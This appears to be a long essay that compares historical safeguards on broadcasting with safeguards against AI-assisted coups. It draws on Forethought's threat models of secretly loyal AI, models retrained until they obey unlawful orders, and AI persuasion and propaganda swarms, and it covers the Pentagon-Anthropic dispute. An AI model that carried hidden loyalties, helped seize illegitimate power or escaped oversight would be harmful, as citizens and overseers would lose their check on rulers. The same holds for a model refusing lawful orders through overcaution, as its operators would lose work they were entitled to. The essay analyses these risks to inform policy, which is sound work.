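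Under the present rules, described in *Public broadcasters to be merged into four “houses” from 2029* (Gore-Langton, 2026), eleven broadcasters share three television channels and five radio stations, coordinated by the NPO. A new group needs 50,000 paying members for a five-year provisional licence and 100,000 for a permanent place. Most of the broadcasters' funding comes from the state budget, because the Netherlands abolished its household fee in 2000.

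### The dispute over Ongehoord Nederland

Ongehoord Nederland (ON, "Unheard Netherlands"), a far-right broadcaster, used these rules to enter the system in 2022. The NPO asked the government to withdraw its licence the next year, but the state secretary, Gunay Uslu, found the legal basis too weak.

In 2026 ON published an online programme containing part of a Hitler speech, and its editor-in-chief remarked that Hitler had put some things "very well". He later left. On 7 September the NPO again asked the minister to withdraw ON's licence. Dagblad010's *NPO verzoekt minister licentie Ongehoord Nederland in te trekken* (2026) reports that the NPO denied acting because of the video. The NPO accused ON of persistently breaking the journalistic code and not cooperating enough with other broadcasters.

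The media minister, Rianne Letschert, announced the next day that she intended to withdraw the licence. She wrote to parliament that she could not withdraw a licence alone and did not judge individual broadcasts (1848.nl, *Besluitvorming inzake aspirant-omroep Ongehoord Nederland*, 2026). According to Nieuws.nl's *Minister* (2026), she argued that the law left her no choice once the media regulator had found that ON persistently broke it. She also cited the NPO's request and two sanctions by the regulator within a year.

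Several right-wing parties doubted her account. Martin Bosma of the Party for Freedom, who disliked ON's message himself, said that people simply wanted to be rid of ON. Mohammed Mohandis of the left-wing party PRO replied that other broadcasters had changed their behaviour after criticism, but ON had not. Dagblad010's *Rechtse partijen sceptisch over intrekken licentie ON!* (2026) reports that MPs also asked how the views ON represented would return to public broadcasting.

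The minister's defence is reasonable on procedure, since the regulator and the NPO had both moved against ON before she did, and Uslu had refused the NPO's request in 2023. But a journalistic code governs how a programme treats its subject, so enforcing it cannot be entirely separate from judging content. The established broadcasters had also asked for ON's removal, whereas in 1934 AVRO and the NCRV had refused to profit from VARA's ban. They may have been right about ON's conduct, but they were not neutral, because the newcomer was their competitor.

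ON can still object and go to court, and the media lawyer Radboud Ribbert expects this could take years, according to Dagblad010's *Advocaat* (2026). Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Letschert houdt ON-stukken geheim voor FVD* (2026) shows that Letschert had not yet made her final decision by 3 November.

### The reform of 2026

Letschert published a bill in September that would replace the 11 broadcasters with four "broadcasting houses" from 2029. The news broadcaster NOS, which has no members, would merge with the educational broadcaster NTR and remain separate from the houses. Several broadcasters have named preferred partners. The Catholic-Protestant KRO-NCRV would join Max, which serves older viewers, and the right-leaning WNL. BNNVARA would join Zwart, which the rapper Akwasi founded to bring more diversity to television.

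The bill would abolish the membership requirement and admit no new broadcasters. Villamedia's *Publieke omroep gaat hervormen* (2026) reports that the houses would have to be foundations, which have no members under Dutch law. Directors and supervisors could serve at most two four-year terms. If the broadcasters cannot agree on partners, the minister may propose a grouping. A broadcaster that finds no partner could lose its place.

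Nieuws.nl's *Letschert* (2026) reports that the reform would end the minister's power to intervene and give the regulator more powers. This would remove a route for political pressure, although ministers would have considerable influence while the houses were being formed. Nieuws.nl's *NPO en omroepen* (2026) reports that the NPO and the broadcasters welcomed the bill. The regulator objected that it has too few clear rules and relies too much on self-regulation. Parliament is due to debate the bill in 2027.

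MPs are already loosening the membership rules. On 2 December, Nieuws.nl's *Publieke omroepen verlost van eis van 50.000 leden* (2026) reported a majority for an amendment dropping the 50,000-member requirement, so that broadcasters would not have to pay for recruitment campaigns before 2029. *Appreciatie amendement van de leden Mohandis en Van der Maas* (2026), Letschert's letter of the same day on 1848.nl, describes a narrower change in which associations inside a merged broadcaster would no longer each need 50,000 members but would still need 100,000 together.

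### What dividing the air protects against

Dividing control makes it hard for a party to take over broadcasting quietly by placing its own people in existing posts. In 1932 Papen could bring all of Germany's regional companies under one ministry. A Dutch politician who wanted the same control through appointments would have had to win over four large associations, most of whose members supported rival parties, or else abolish them openly, as the German occupiers later did. But no Dutch government tried to end democracy, and the Dutch Nazi party won only 4.2% of the vote in 1937, so this protection never faced a serious test from within.

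Dividing broadcasting among groups protects only the parts that are divided. Before the war the associations made their own programmes, but one commission censored them all. Today they rely on one state budget, which a hostile majority could cut without appointing any editors.

The system also needs groups that people care enough about to join and defend. People who want many AI providers hope for a similar safeguard, though a company's customers do not normally choose its directors. Dutch membership already did little to tie people to a broadcaster by the time they could get it with a television guide, and the reform would remove even that requirement. From 2029 a new movement could no longer earn a place on the public channels by signing up members. Dutch broadcasting was last closed to new groups in this way before 1967, and groups without a licence broadcast from ships at that time, but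 they can now publish online.

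## How obedient AI differs from a transmitter

Most disputes over broadcasting were about who could speak to the public. A broadcast achieves nothing unless people who hear it act, so a ruler who controlled every transmitter still needed soldiers, police and informers. Obedient AI could do part of their work. Critics of the comparison with broadcasting think this difference makes the history a poor guide.

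### Speer's "uncritical recipient of orders"

Albert Speer thought radio had already made subordinates more like machines. He addressed the Nuremberg court for the last time on 31 August 1946, as footage in the Robert H. Jackson Center's *closing statement of the defense* shows. In that statement, which Huxley quotes, Speer said that earlier dictators had needed capable assistants even at the lowest level, "men who could think and act independently", but that modern communications had let Hitler "mechanize the lower leadership", producing "the new type of the uncritical recipient of orders". A passage that Huxley left out also names the telephone and the teleprinter, which carried orders from the top straight to the lowest units, so Speer's claim was as much about the chain of command as about propaganda.

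This argument also served Speer's defence, because if technology had made people obey, men like him were less to blame. The historian Richard Overy describes him at Nuremberg playing the part of an unpolitical expert whom Hitler had blinded until the last year of the war. The Times Higher Education book review *Smooth cog in Nazi machine* credits his lawyer, Hans Flächsner, with largely creating this "Speer myth". The court convicted Speer, mainly for using slave labour, and sentenced him to 20 years.

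Speer's own conduct also counts against the theory. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure as the army retreated, and Speer persuaded several military and political leaders to ignore the order. If they had been uncritical recipients of orders, they would have carried it out.

Huxley accepted Speer's account but thought the Nazis had not had time to condition their lower leaders, and that this might be one reason they failed. The officials in his novel behave "almost as predictably as machines" because the state has bred and trained them to. He expected later dictators to condition people in the same way. The newer worry is that a dictator could replace many of those people with obedient AI.

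### Rulers' dependence on other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), starting from the observation that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, stall, strike or leak, which spreads power through society even where the law does not.

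Twentieth-century rulers and rebels depended on people who could refuse to help them. Finland's army chief would not side with the Lapua rebels in 1932, and conscripts who heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios helped to stop the generals' coup in Algiers in 1961. Rulers wanted propaganda partly because of this dependence. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) follows the philosopher Adam Morton in separating the people who commit atrocities from the bureaucrats who authorise them and the ideologues who direct both groups. Propaganda gives those who commit atrocities a reason to do so. The bureaucrats need not believe it, as long as it is plausible enough to justify their approval. A ruler whose AI systems both authorised and carried out atrocities would have less need to justify them.

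Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this dependence. All three assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. AI systems were well short of that when Forethought published the argument in April 2025.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems in an institution openly obey its leader above everything else. Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict, so in some situations they obey illegal orders. A coup would not require automating the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

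Another difference is that an AI system can be secretly loyal, appearing to serve its institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could tell the company's AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after, until some of those models were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. In 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to insert into a prominent model unnoticed. It expected both obstacles to weaken once AI did most AI research, although the tools for detecting hidden loyalties would also improve.

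The last difference is exclusive access. Companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and each month's lead would matter more if progress sped up. A few executives or officials could then have far better help with strategy, hacking and weapons than anyone who might oppose them. If many groups had the same help, they could keep each other in check.

These arguments depend on many things going wrong at once. Armies test what they buy and can use several suppliers, and courts, legislators and journalists would watch any government that tried to put a president's wishes above the law. A ruler would also still depend on the people who run power stations and make computer chips until robots could do that work. The ruler would probably come to depend on fewer people before depending on no one. Even that would weaken a check on the ruler's power, because a few hundred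 engineers are easier to pay or threaten than an army.

Human refusal is also a weaker check than the argument may suggest. Chinese soldiers cleared the streets of Beijing in 1989. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion let his roughly 500 men opt out of a massacre of Jews at Józefów in Poland, and only about a dozen did so at once.

### Ten commanders and ten copies

Human soldiers each make up their own minds, but copies of a single AI model may not decide independently of one another.

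Suppose a president orders ten commanders to help close parliament, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten comply is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. Now suppose ten copies of one AI model hold those posts, and there is a 30% chance that the model's training makes it refuse such an order. If the copies respond alike, there is a 70% chance that all ten comply.

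The comparison changes if the president doesn't need all ten:

| Commanders needed | Chance of getting them from ten people | Chance of getting them from ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 2.8% | 70% |
| At least 7 | 65% | 70% |
| At least 6 | 85% | 70% |
| At least 3 | 99.8% | 70% |

A plotter who needs only a few of ten units would do better with human commanders, because a few of the ten will almost always agree. Copies of one AI help a plotter who needs nearly all of the units. The number needed depends on what the units that refuse do. If they stay in barracks, three commanders may be enough, but if they fight back, the plotter may need all ten.

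The same correlation can work in the public's favour. If one model fills all ten posts and has a 30% chance of refusing the order, all ten posts refuse together 30% of the time. Ten people deciding independently, each with the same 30% chance, would all refuse about six times in a million.

The example exaggerates the contrast. People's decisions are partly correlated too, because officers watch what other officers do. That is one reason plotters hurry to the radio station to announce that they have won. Copies of a model may also respond differently if they receive different information or differently worded orders.

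But the example also leaves out the plotter's biggest advantage with AI, which is being able to test beforehand whether it will obey. Anyone who sounds out ten officers about a coup risks arrest. Someone with private access to a model can test the order on it thousands of times and, if it refuses, try to retrain it. The 70% could then rise close to 100%. So it matters a great deal who can retrain the models a government uses and whether anyone else would notice.

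### Secrecy, surveillance and private owners

Broadcasts were public, so opponents and foreign governments could listen to whatever Goebbels put on the air. The instructions behind the programmes were often private. French information ministers, for example, telephoned the heads of broadcasting about the evening news. But the programmes still went out to everyone, and the people who took the calls could talk about them. By contrast, instructions to an AI system can stay in logs that only its controller may read.

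The system's output can also be hard to see. Klincewicz and colleagues point out that a radio broadcast carries the same words to everyone, even if it includes hints that only some listeners will understand, whereas AI can write different propaganda for each person. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, vary their style and seem to be unconnected citizens. A German who switched on the radio in 1934 knew that the government was behind it, but someone who met these personas online might think that their neighbours had changed their minds.

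Schroeder and colleagues present this danger largely as a projection. The best-known such operation before generative AI, Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, relied on human staff. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that held the campaign back. They add that it may also have aimed to spread distrust, which measuring opinions and turnout would not detect.

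A transmitter can't detect who is listening to it, which is why the Nazis needed wireless wardens. AI can read and sort messages as well as write them, so it could do much of the wardens' work. The Kennedy administration needed tax officials to audit conservative broadcasters, and AI could do some of that work too. Forethought argues that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully but selectively, against opponents.

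Private companies also lead the development of AI, with governments among their customers, whereas Weimar's postal ministry owned the transmitters and governments elsewhere decided who could have one. A ruler who wanted to control AI would have to win over or coerce those companies, which Hitler's ministers did not have to do with radio in January 1933. But a company's leaders could themselves be the danger, and Forethought considers them the most likely source of secret loyalties. Alfred Hugenberg, the owner of newspapers and newsreels who joined Hitler's cabinet, is the closest parallel in the history of mass media, but his companies never gave him any armed force.

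Citizens can use AI too, whereas the People's Receiver only let them listen. An opposition group can use a chatbot to check a minister's figures, translate a leaflet or plan a campaign. This is the most hopeful of the differences, because no interwar dictatorship gave its subjects anything comparable. Access to AI would help citizens much less if their AI were far weaker than the government's, or if the company supplying it took orders from the government.

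Other countries may be less able to defeat a dictatorship that has obedient AI than they were to defeat dictatorships in 1945. Forethought suggests that very fast AI progress could put one country so far ahead that the leaders of a coup there could in effect control the rest of the world. AI systems could also keep pursuing a ruler's goals long after the ruler dies, whereas Franco's death opened the way to elections in Spain. These are the most speculative parts of the argument, because they require one country to hold a long lead while its rivals neither catch up nor deter it with nuclear weapons.

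### How persuasive AI is

AI is most like radio when it speaks to the public, and researchers have studied this use in large experiments. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate their agreement again. The measured effect is the difference between this group and a control group that has no persuasive conversation.

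Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested AI persuasion on 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. A chat with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, the closest thing in the experiment to a broadcast. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average, which weakens the case for fearing personalised propaganda most. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

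Under those instructions, the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive models made more claims of every sort. Inaccuracy does not seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model instructed to invent information was no more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not "more compelling than truth".

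*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. In a test with real money, canvassers who had raised funds for Save the Children persuaded people to give about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more.

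Speed appears to explain the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore does little to build lasting support for a government, but a government could have AI talk with each person many times, just as radio stations broadcast every day.

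Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Similarly, radio in Rwanda and occupied Italy mainly mobilised people who were already willing to fight.

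*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. AI, which could argue for either side, moved people's preferences between the top two candidates by more than traditional video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

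These numbers measure something different from radio's. The German radio studies estimated changes in vote share, whereas an effect of 13 points in an AI experiment means that average agreement with a statement rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale just after the conversation. Participants in the study with debaters were paid volunteers who typically chatted about politics for 14 minutes, which few people would do unprompted, while radio reached people who had switched it on for the music. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how convincing it is.

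Simple precautions may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that developers or users can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning roughly halved how much the AI changed participants' views. Also telling them which way the AI would argue made no further difference, and the warning did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally. But participants read the warning immediately before talking to the AI, and a government that ran the AI would have no reason to show it.

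### Choke points and inherited systems

AI most resembles broadcasting in who controls the equipment. The most capable AI comes from a few developers, much as radio came from a few transmitters. Forethought expects the number of developers to fall as costs rise, and thinks governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons.

When a few companies supply the AI, they have power even if every customer has equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if all sides in a campaign use the same few AI systems, the companies that build them can tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Such a decision would take effect in every conversation at once, much as Papen's interior ministry could put the "Government Hour" on every German station. A listener in 1932 could at least hear that the programme was one-sided, whereas a user whose chatbot argues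 well for one policy and badly for another might never compare the two.

The other similarity is that a new ruler can inherit a working system, as Frick inherited Weimar's radio. One of Forethought's scenarios begins with a popular president who puts AI throughout the government and tells it to give priority to presidential directives, with only minimal checks that its actions are legal. Even if that president never abused the system, the next one would take it over on the first day in office. Emergencies make such a system more likely, because governments in a crisis tend to install systems quickly and postpone the safeguards.

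When the Nazis took over German radio, they also inherited its staff, and they spent months replacing people who resigned or whom they did not trust. If a government had replaced such people with obedient AI, its successor would face no resignations. Resistance would depend on whether the developers had trained the AI to refuse unlawful orders, and on whether the successor could remove that training.

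## Which broadcasting safeguards could work for AI

Optimists think societies can absorb AI through ordinary institutions, as they absorbed electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work before they can use it well. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around the motors. Narayanan's slides of the same title describe a "big gap between models and products".

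If this is right, courts, regulators and professions will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted organisations because that would concentrate power. In a companion guide of September 2025, they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, the kind that matters most for a coup. It also lists mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks that deserve more attention. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay in Jotwell adds that its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. So someone can accept the whole essay and still want strict limits on how governments use AI.

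In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) doubt that courts, universities and the press will be able to adapt. They think these institutions are strong because they can change while staying legitimate, and that AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) introduces an interview with them by explaining that the damage does not depend on anyone misusing AI. Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes their warning that without rules "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

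That prediction goes too far, because the argument rests mainly on how AI systems are designed, and it would need evidence that institutions decline faster when they use more AI. But the argument is right that AI differs from broadcasting, since officials who regulate AI may well use it to draft the rules, whereas the Crawford committee did not use radio to write its report on radio.

Governments have also adopted AI quickly, which is some evidence against the hopeful view that institutions can adapt to it. American intelligence and defence agencies were using Anthropic's Claude models by 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

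### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over whether an AI supplier may limit how a government uses its technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

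Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also wrote that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

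After Anthropic refused, on 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and that this was unlawful retaliation. She set aside one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She noted that the threat to compel supply was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was dangerous.

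On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

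On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

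The government has a democratic argument. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses. Voters elected Trump, not Amodei, and a private company with a veto over the army would hold unaccountable power. But "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not yet written the relevant law. If Congress passed rules on AI surveillance, neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have to set those limits.

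### Several suppliers

Broadcasting was hardest to capture where several groups controlled it, as in the Netherlands and West Germany. Forethought recommends a similar safeguard for military AI, with governments buying from several independent providers and no single person directing enough of it to stage a coup. A hidden loyalty in one company's models would then affect only part of the army, and different companies' models would be less likely to respond the same way to an unlawful order.

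Having several suppliers restrains the suppliers better than it restrains the government that buys from them. Weimar Germany had nine regional broadcasting companies, but Papen could direct them all once they were under one ministry. Hegseth's contract clause has a similar effect. If every supplier must allow any lawful use, adding suppliers does not make a refusal more likely.

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, though only in a personal capacity. This was somewhat like the solidarity that Dutch broadcasters showed VARA in 1934. Several technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. But Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

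No current American law requires the government to use several AI suppliers as a protection against a coup. White House purchasing rules from April 2025 direct agencies to avoid depending on one AI vendor, but mainly for reasons of cost and competition, and the rules do not cover national security systems.

### Publicly funded models

The AI counterpart of a public broadcaster is a model that taxpayers fund and an independent body runs. Switzerland has one called Apertus, a language model that two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It has up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The institutions published the parameters, the training methods and documentation of the data, so anyone can run the model or check how they made it.

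The Swiss government appoints the board overseeing the two universities that developed Apertus, and parliament approves their funding. Public broadcasters were vulnerable because they depended on politicians in the same way. This arrangement is probably safe in Switzerland, as the BBC's was in Britain, but a two-thirds majority like Orbán's could replace the board and end the funding. Legislatures can withdraw funding quickly, as the US Congress did in 2025 with money it had already promised to public media.

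Publishing a model openly adds a protection that broadcasters never had. A government that took over the BBC would control its broadcasts immediately, but a government that took over the Apertus team could not change the copies of the model that people had already downloaded. Those copies would become outdated, though, and Apertus was already much weaker than the best commercial models when it was released.

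A public model mainly affects what citizens are told, because it gives them answers that neither a company nor a minister can alter. It would not stop a defence ministry from using another model to run drones or sort intercepted messages. A government could also use the idea of a public model to justify a single national AI project. If that project had the best models and one minister directed it, it would resemble Papen's radio system more than the BBC.

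### Neutrality rules

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes admitting uncertainty, and neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. A company that breaks these terms may have to pay for the removal of its model.

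The order is milder than the Fairness Doctrine in some respects. It covers only what the government buys, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. A company can also satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind its model. This is similar to the transparency rules that Tworek prefers to rules on content.

The order still risks failing as balance rules did in American broadcasting, where officials chose whom to investigate. Its example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president's opponents support. Another president could keep the rule and name a different ideology. The government did not use the order against Anthropic, but Trump called the company a "radical left, woke company" in his February announcement, so suppliers could reasonably worry about how officials would judge neutrality.

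A neutrality rule also would not protect against a coup, because it restricts what a model tells people and not what its controller can order it to do. A model could give balanced answers about abortion and taxes while helping a president identify which officers to dismiss.

### Emergency powers that lapse

Britain gave up Regulation 2D promptly because ministers had tied it to victory. In an emergency, an AI counterpart would let a government suspend its normal limits, such as a ban on mass surveillance, but only until a fixed date unless the legislature voted to extend the suspension. Unlike most of the other safeguards, this would bind the government.

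The powers at issue in 2026 have weaker limits. Most powers under the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, expire unless Congress renews them, but Congress has done so dozens of times. The designation that the appeals court upheld has no end date. Bot Mutiny reports that the court accepted urgency as a reason to hear Anthropic's objections only after the exclusion. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict, but it did not make the designation lapse when the conflict ended.

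Expiry would also be harder to enforce for AI than for a wartime agency. Byron Price's censors stopped work, but a model on a government's own computers would remain usable after a deadline. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into the Pentagon's Claude models and could not see how officials used them, so it could not have switched them off. The government still needs new versions, because, as the appeals court put it, the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". A supplier could therefore slowly reduce a model's value by no longer updating it after the deadline, unless the government compelled further updates, as Hegseth threatened to do.

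### Rules against helping to seize power

Forethought proposes an AI equivalent of militant democracy, in which government contracts and developers' published descriptions of how their models should behave would both include rules against assisting coups. Models would follow the law, and those that do AI research would refuse to insert secret loyalties into AI systems. Independent groups would test whether the models complied.

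OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists red lines that apply to every use of them. These rule out persecution, mass surveillance and "eroding participation in civic processes". They do not mention coups, although a coup would involve several of these things. The Spec also ranks instructions so that a developer's or user's request cannot override OpenAI's fundamental rules. When two of those rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI admitted that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

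OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

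Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines and the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. He welcomed a new section that requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that someone has compromised that oversight. Models also may not delegate a task to get around a prohibition.

An AI that supports human oversight could help or hinder a coup. If its own goals are bad, it is safer when people can correct it, but a plotter who controls the company that makes it could then retrain it to help with the coup. An AI's report that its oversight had been compromised would help only if it reached somebody outside the plot.

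Anthropic's equivalent, a constitution for Claude published in January 2026, is more explicit. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic itself asks. Its reasoning resembles Forethought's. Claude should refuse, as some of a plotter's human helpers would have. But the document covered Anthropic's generally available models, and the company acknowledged that some specialised models did not fully fit it. It is therefore unclear whether the constitution bound the models Anthropic built for national security customers.

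Of the five safeguards, these rules come closest to replacing the soldier who refuses to obey. Their weakness is that the company writes them. OpenAI alone sets the top level of its Spec, and new managers, or current ones under threat, could rewrite it. Weimar's radio rules had the same weakness, since they did not bind the government that enforced them.

A rule against "illegitimate" power also works only if someone can recognise such power. Loewenstein believed Konstantin Päts's story of a fascist plot in Estonia. A model given only Päts's account might make the same mistake, while an overly suspicious one could refuse lawful orders during a real revolt, such as Finland's in 1932. Concrete rules would reduce this problem. For example, a model could refuse to help cancel a scheduled election or arrest legislators without a judge's order, whatever reason the user gave.

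Contracts can also set such limits, but the Anthropic case shows that they do little alone. Lin found that Anthropic's two bans were "purely contractual" and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. European law would not fill the gap, because the EU's AI Act bans practices such as social scoring but exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, still thinks the fight could not have taken this form in Europe.

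### How long the safeguards took

Countries took between about 4 and 29 years to put the main broadcasting safeguards in place:

| Country | First regular broadcasts | Safeguard | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1922 | Public corporation, 1927 | 4 years |
| United States | 1920 | Licensing commission, 1927 | 6 years |
| Netherlands | 1919 | Airtime divided among associations, 1930 | 10 years |
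| West Germany | 1923 | Public broadcaster independent of ministers, 1948 | 24 years |
| Japan | 1925 | NHK independent of the government, 1950 | 25 years |
| United States | 1920 | Fairness Doctrine, 1949 | 29 years |

The German and Japanese safeguards came only after military defeat. Hitler took control of German radio a little over nine years after regular broadcasting began, so a country could have less time to set up safeguards than the slower countries needed.

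Measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI is now about as old as British broadcasting was when the BBC received its charter. This comparison depends on the starting date, because AI that can act for its user has spread much more recently than chatbots have.

Institutions may have less time to adapt to AI than they had with radio. Goebbels needed years to put receivers into most German homes, but a ministry can give new software to all its staff in weeks. Suppliers also replace their models often, so officials may finish testing one version after its successor is already in use. The courts acted fairly fast by their own standards, but took almost six months to reach a final ruling on the first designation of Anthropic. By then, the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude were nearly over.

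Mistakes may also be harder to undo with AI. Hungarians and Poles could vote out the governments that captured their broadcasters. Voters might not get that chance if a ruler no longer needed human soldiers to keep power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives some reason to expect institutions to have more time to adapt. Armies still consist overwhelmingly of people, and replacing them would take factories, training and money as well as better software. Institutions also have more to work with than they did in the 1920s. Judges had decades of free speech law to apply to Anthropic's case, and developers have published rules against using AI to seize power before anyone has done so. Sykes's committee showed similar foresight about radio in 1923.

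*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show they will continue to resemble those of earlier technologies. That is a fair objection, and it suggests putting safeguards in place while adoption is still slow. The essay instead concludes that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up. Such a race would tempt governments to postpone the safeguards.

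Contract terms are the quickest of these safeguards to introduce, since a government can write them into its next purchase without a new law. A government can also remove them just as quickly, as Hegseth did for the whole Pentagon in his memorandum of January 2026.
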